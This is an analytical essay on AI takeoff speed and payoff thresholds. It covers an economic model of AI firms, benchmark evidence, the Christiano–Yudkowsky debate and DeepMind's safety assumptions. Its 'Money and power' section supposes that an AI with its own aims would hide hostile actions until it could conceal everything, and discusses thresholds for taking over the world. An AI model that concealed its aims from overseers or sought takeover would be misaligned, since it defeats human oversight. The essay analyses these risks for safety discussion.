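People working together in a company can outperform AI that beats each of them individually. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give an example with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Their formula penalises weakness in either skill, so each specialist working alone has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers has a competence of 5. AI that scored 3 on both skills would therefore be better than either kind of specialist alone but worse than the team.

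The model's threshold concerns coordination, meaning how well agents work together as their number grows. The most productive size for a firm in the example is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination score. At a score of 0.75, typical of the human specialists, the most productive size is six workers. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. If the score is above 1, each worker gains more from colleagues than it loses by dividing attention among them, so a larger firm is always more productive. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm then takes over.

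This is an abrupt change in an industry's structure, but whether value also jumps depends on the size of the market. By the example's formula, a firm of a million AI agents would produce only about 15% more per agent at a coordination score of 1.01 than at 1.00. Productivity jumps at exactly 1 only if the market, and so the firm, can grow without limit.

Jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly in the same model. When AI gets better at the tasks inside a mixed firm, the firm reduces its human staff bit by bit. But when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, all twelve specialists in the example lose their jobs at once. The saving from switching still starts at zero, as it did for the single employer. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They think poor coordination among current AI systems helps explain why rapid gains in ability have had so little effect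 on employment so far.

### Evidence from current AI

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for abrupt crossings of the human level in ordinary office work. They asked experienced workers to rate AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. Across all 41 models, 60% of responses were good enough to use without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. When AI reaches the human level therefore depends on which human standard an employer applies.

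The researchers found little sign of sudden crossings. AI's chance of success was only about seven percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On tasks that took people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

A test of whole projects at almost the same time gave a very different result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, that had typically taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges counted an AI's work as a success only if it was at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The following April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior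 view* (2026) still described AI as failing at over 95% of such projects.

By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's product page gives 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a much smaller difference. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, from the research group Epoch AI, put Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. The website Globaia explains that the index has no natural zero, so only the distance between models is meaningful. Five points is a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress.

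The rate at which AI met a professional standard thus doubled with only a small general gain. That could happen if many projects were just beyond the reach of the earlier models. Pass rates usually rise with ability along an S-shaped curve that is steepest around 50%. On the standard logistic version, the rise from 2.5% to 20.8%, which took about a year, needed about 2.3 units of ability. The further rise to 41.3% needed about one unit, or roughly five months of progress at the same pace. That is close to the four months implied by the Epoch index, though three scores are not much data for fitting a curve. Even in percentage points, the latest gain equals only about a year of earlier progress, whereas AI Impacts looks for jumps of ten years or more.

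The doubling is also specific to this test. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work that Anthropic reports, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were about level in head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

The success rate also doesn't measure income. The projects cost $633 on average but the median was $200, so a few expensive ones account for much of the money. AI could complete many cheap projects and still account for little of the total spending. A client also can't know in advance which projects AI will get right. Suppose the client tries AI first, checks the result, and hires a professional if it fails. If AI is equally likely to succeed at any price, a 20.8% success rate saves an average of about $132 per project before the cost of checking, and a 41.3% rate saves about $261. If checking costs $150, AI isn't worth trying at the lower rate but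 saves about $111 per project at the higher one.

The success rate also counts work that falls slightly short as failure. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had judges compare AI systems with one another, and found steady improvement even while nearly every project failed. Mertens and colleagues had a category for responses that help a worker but need editing. AI can be valuable in this way long before it can do a job unaided. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI agents already make AI companies more productive, but research there would probably stop within weeks if the agents had to do it alone.

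## What the argument changes in the dispute over takeoff speed

Whether AI becomes valuable long before it can replace people is also central to the dispute over takeoff. In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that it would. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated Christiano by chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes much of the essay.

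### Christiano's case for a smooth rise

Christiano thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that produces almost as much economic growth and military power. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

The payoff-thresholds argument casts doubt on the idea that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact as a slightly better one. Evolution seems to provide a counterexample, since chimpanzee brains are much like human ones but chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano replies that natural selection never favoured that kind of usefulness. A process that gradually improves what it optimises for can still change other things abruptly. He expects AI's usefulness to rise smoothly because developers will be optimising for it.

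He applies this to "universality", roughly the ability to keep learning without limit. If universality is extremely valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first universal systems will be weak. Similarly, if the next island were worth a fortune, shipbuilders could give up cargo space for extra provisions and reach it years earlier with nearly empty boats. Income from the island would then grow as the boats carried more. Unlike the effort reply, this only requires giving up something else, not spending more.

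Christiano also uses the effort reply. He argues that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier. That would have bought an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and six months of enormous profits.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. He put recent growth at 3–4%, which doubles output in about 20 years. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts looked for times when output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, when the records are sparse. A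 takeoff that failed Christiano's test would therefore have almost no precedent.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that some precursor will always exist but denies that it must have much impact. He objects to the intuition that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the effect. He asks, for example, which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

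One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile that researchers built at the University of Chicago. He says an almost critical pile did come first, but only about an hour earlier. He compares neutron multiplication factors (the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to) of 0.999 and 1.001. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations fewer than one is left at 0.999, but there are about 22 million at 1.001.

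But the growth rate doesn't jump. At a factor of 1.0001, the same 10,000 generations multiply the neutrons by only 2.7. How sudden the change looks depends on how fast the factor rises compared with the length of a generation. Christiano argues similarly that if one self-improving AI could run away in a day, an earlier one could have run away in a month, and would have done so first.

Yudkowsky's example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is closer to a pure payoff threshold. AlphaFold 2 was the first version good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. Christiano guessed that its value was fairly small. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth much more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it worked well. Comparing value with cost would be a reasonable check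 on the effort reply, but neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had an estimate of what AlphaFold 2 was worth.

Yudkowsky also argued that neither version had much effect on the wider world, because medicine was not limited by scientific ability. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up most of the remaining time. If testing and approval take 300 days, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the 301-day process by less than a day, and further improvements in design can't help much. Yudkowsky thinks this continues until an AI is capable enough to get around the bureaucracy. Institutions then create the threshold, much like the regulator who banned AI from a job until it was 95% reliable.

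Christiano agrees that barriers of this kind could produce a sudden change. He thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, and then one day become willing. But he doubts that the whole economy works like vaccine approval. He says AI could help make factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and he thinks it unlikely that every country would block them. Yudkowsky says that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as OpenAI's programming model Codex.

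Yudkowsky also expects some jumps in ability, and he cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a break in the trend. But his objection to Christiano doesn't depend on such jumps, because the two would still disagree about how ability turns into impact even if every technical metric stayed on trend.

### Money and power

Near the end of the debate, Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky did not really expect anyone to "come out of nowhere" with a model that earns a lot of money, even if they could do so with one that ends the world. Yudkowsky largely agreed, adding that the dangerous system might also be the first to pass some technical threshold, like a nuclear pile reaching a multiplication factor of one. He therefore puts little weight on the economic half of the payoff-thresholds argument and cares instead about the threshold at which a system can take over the world.

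The effort reply has less force here. A slightly better translation program earns slightly more, which pays for the next improvement, but nobody sells partial progress toward a takeover. Christiano's nearest equivalent is the military argument that if an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, someone else could have spent less earlier, gained a fairly large advantage, and used it to take the owner's assets.

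That works only if a partial advantage is worth using, and Yudkowsky thinks it often would not be. People with a powerful but insufficient AI might hide it, because demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention and win them nothing. An AI with its own aims would have a similar reason to wait. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing hostile until it was sure it could hide everything.

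As with the 20-step job, a small gain in the chance of hiding each act can greatly raise the chance of hiding a whole plan. An AI could therefore get better at concealment smoothly but change its behaviour all at once, and its earlier good behaviour would not be evidence against such a change.

Power also depends on what rivals can do. Suppose two sides have strengths a and b, and the first wins a conflict with probability aᵏ/(aᵏ + bᵏ), where k measures how decisive a difference in strength is. If both sides double their strength every year and the first is six months ahead, it is always about 1.41 times as strong. It wins 59% of the time if k = 1 and 97% of the time if k = 10. These probabilities stay the same as the technology improves, because both sides improve at the same rate. The threshold for being able to take over is therefore a certain size of lead, and steady progress crosses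 it only if the lead grows.

Christiano expects large leads to be hard to get because he thinks companies will be investing trillions of dollars by then. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replies that a trillion dollars of investment might not cover the approach that turns out to matter. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a small project compared with total spending on better ways to travel, and the first atomic pile was small compared with military research. He thinks both of these decisive prototypes came from areas where few others were investing.

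### World output as a measure

Christiano used income because he knew no other general way to identify developments that people care about. Several objections to using world output as a measure follow from treating power as a separate payoff. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, in which case the measure would give no warning. In a milder historical example, European powers ruled large parts of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, more than a century before world economic growth sped up greatly.

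A rapid rise in what AI systems can do (a capability takeoff) can also come long before a rapid rise in their effect on the world (an impact takeoff). Training a better model may take months, while firms may need years to adopt it and regulators may need years to approve it. A capability takeoff could therefore finish before the economic impact was visible. But an AI that could seize control would not have to wait for firms or regulators, so impact could also arrive suddenly after a long delay.

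Price statistics can also hide a large change. Suppose statisticians measure output with a fixed basket of goods that costs $100, and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If that half became a thousand times cheaper, the income would still buy only twice as much, because the other half would still cost $50.

Christiano's test can even give the answer "fast" when nothing has jumped. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could accelerate smoothly for years while remaining a small part of the economy, so that total output hardly changes until AI is about to transform it. In a comment that is evidently his, Christiano considers an economy where output is simply the sum of what people and AI produce. The following figures apply that model to three growth rates, with human output held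 constant:

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200% | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | 100% | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 50% | 1.5 times |

If AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, the takeoff is clearly slow by Christiano's test. At 3 times a year, total output would fall just short of doubling in four years, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. At 4 times, the takeoff is fast, even though AI output still grows at a constant rate. The result depends on the growth rate, and the model has no threshold.

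In the same comment, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to 40–50%. He put almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to the kind of abrupt leap that Yudkowsky's side of the debate had in mind. He also thought the takeoff would be slower because people and AI would produce more together than separately, as when people fill the gaps in what AI can do.

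### What safety plans assume

The dispute affects how people prepare for advanced AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing the debate, notes that people who expect a slow takeoff have less reason to get every technical detail right in advance and more reason to build the capacity to influence governments and companies as the technology arrives.

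Google DeepMind's safety strategy, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes "approximate continuity". Under this assumption, general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Progress could still be sudden over time. If AI systems began doing ten years' worth of research every year, capabilities could leap from one year to the next and still be on trend for the amount of research.

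This assumption lets the company test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before much stronger models arrive, rather than design for arbitrarily powerful AI from the start. Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, fairly small and confined to narrow skills. They found only a few tasks on which a model had gone from chance to over 90% accuracy in one step. In their two examples, a set of mathematical word problems and a task chosen to trip up language models, training computation had risen roughly tenfold or more.

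They cite the AI Impacts study as evidence that large jumps are rare in technology generally, and Grace and Christiano for the view that the arguments for a future discontinuity are weak. They find threshold effects the most compelling of those arguments. Some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many new abilities "all at once". But they reason that other technologies have thresholds too and discontinuities are still rare, so the impact is "likely to be minimal".

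Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps only models above a certain size. But results with written reasoning improve smoothly as models grow, both below and above that size, which is just the point where they begin to exceed the results of direct answers.

That is good evidence about ability, but smooth growth in ability is already a premise of the payoff-thresholds argument. The historical record that Shah and colleagues rely on contains few measures of overall value and none of the ability to take over the world. They acknowledge part of this problem when they discuss all-or-nothing scoring. They write that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric" and that it is not clear anyone can predict it from a smoother one. They add that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the surprise.

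Shah and colleagues are also reassured that the main dangers require a model to carry out complex plans reliably, so a moderate jump in ability might not be enough to make a model dangerous. But reliability can rise fastest on long plans, as in the 20-step job. A developer could get much more notice of such a rise by testing the individual steps than by waiting for models to complete the whole plan. DeepMind's strategy includes setting danger thresholds in advance and forecasting when models will reach them, which helps if the thresholds are in the right places.

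*If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers only "Probably" to the question of whether AI will cross critical thresholds. Its main evidence is the comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains have the same main parts as human brains but are a third or a quarter of the size. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened up. The comparison shows that such a gap is possible, but Christiano's point that evolution was not optimising for usefulness weakens it as a forecast for AI.

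According to the supplement, nobody knows what took humans over the threshold, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar one. The missing piece might be better long-term memory, or something researchers aren't watching. The book's case for extinction requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly, so it doesn't depend on thresholds. But the supplement argues that thresholds make delay riskier, because there may be very little time left to act by the time AI is a little better than every human at every mental task.
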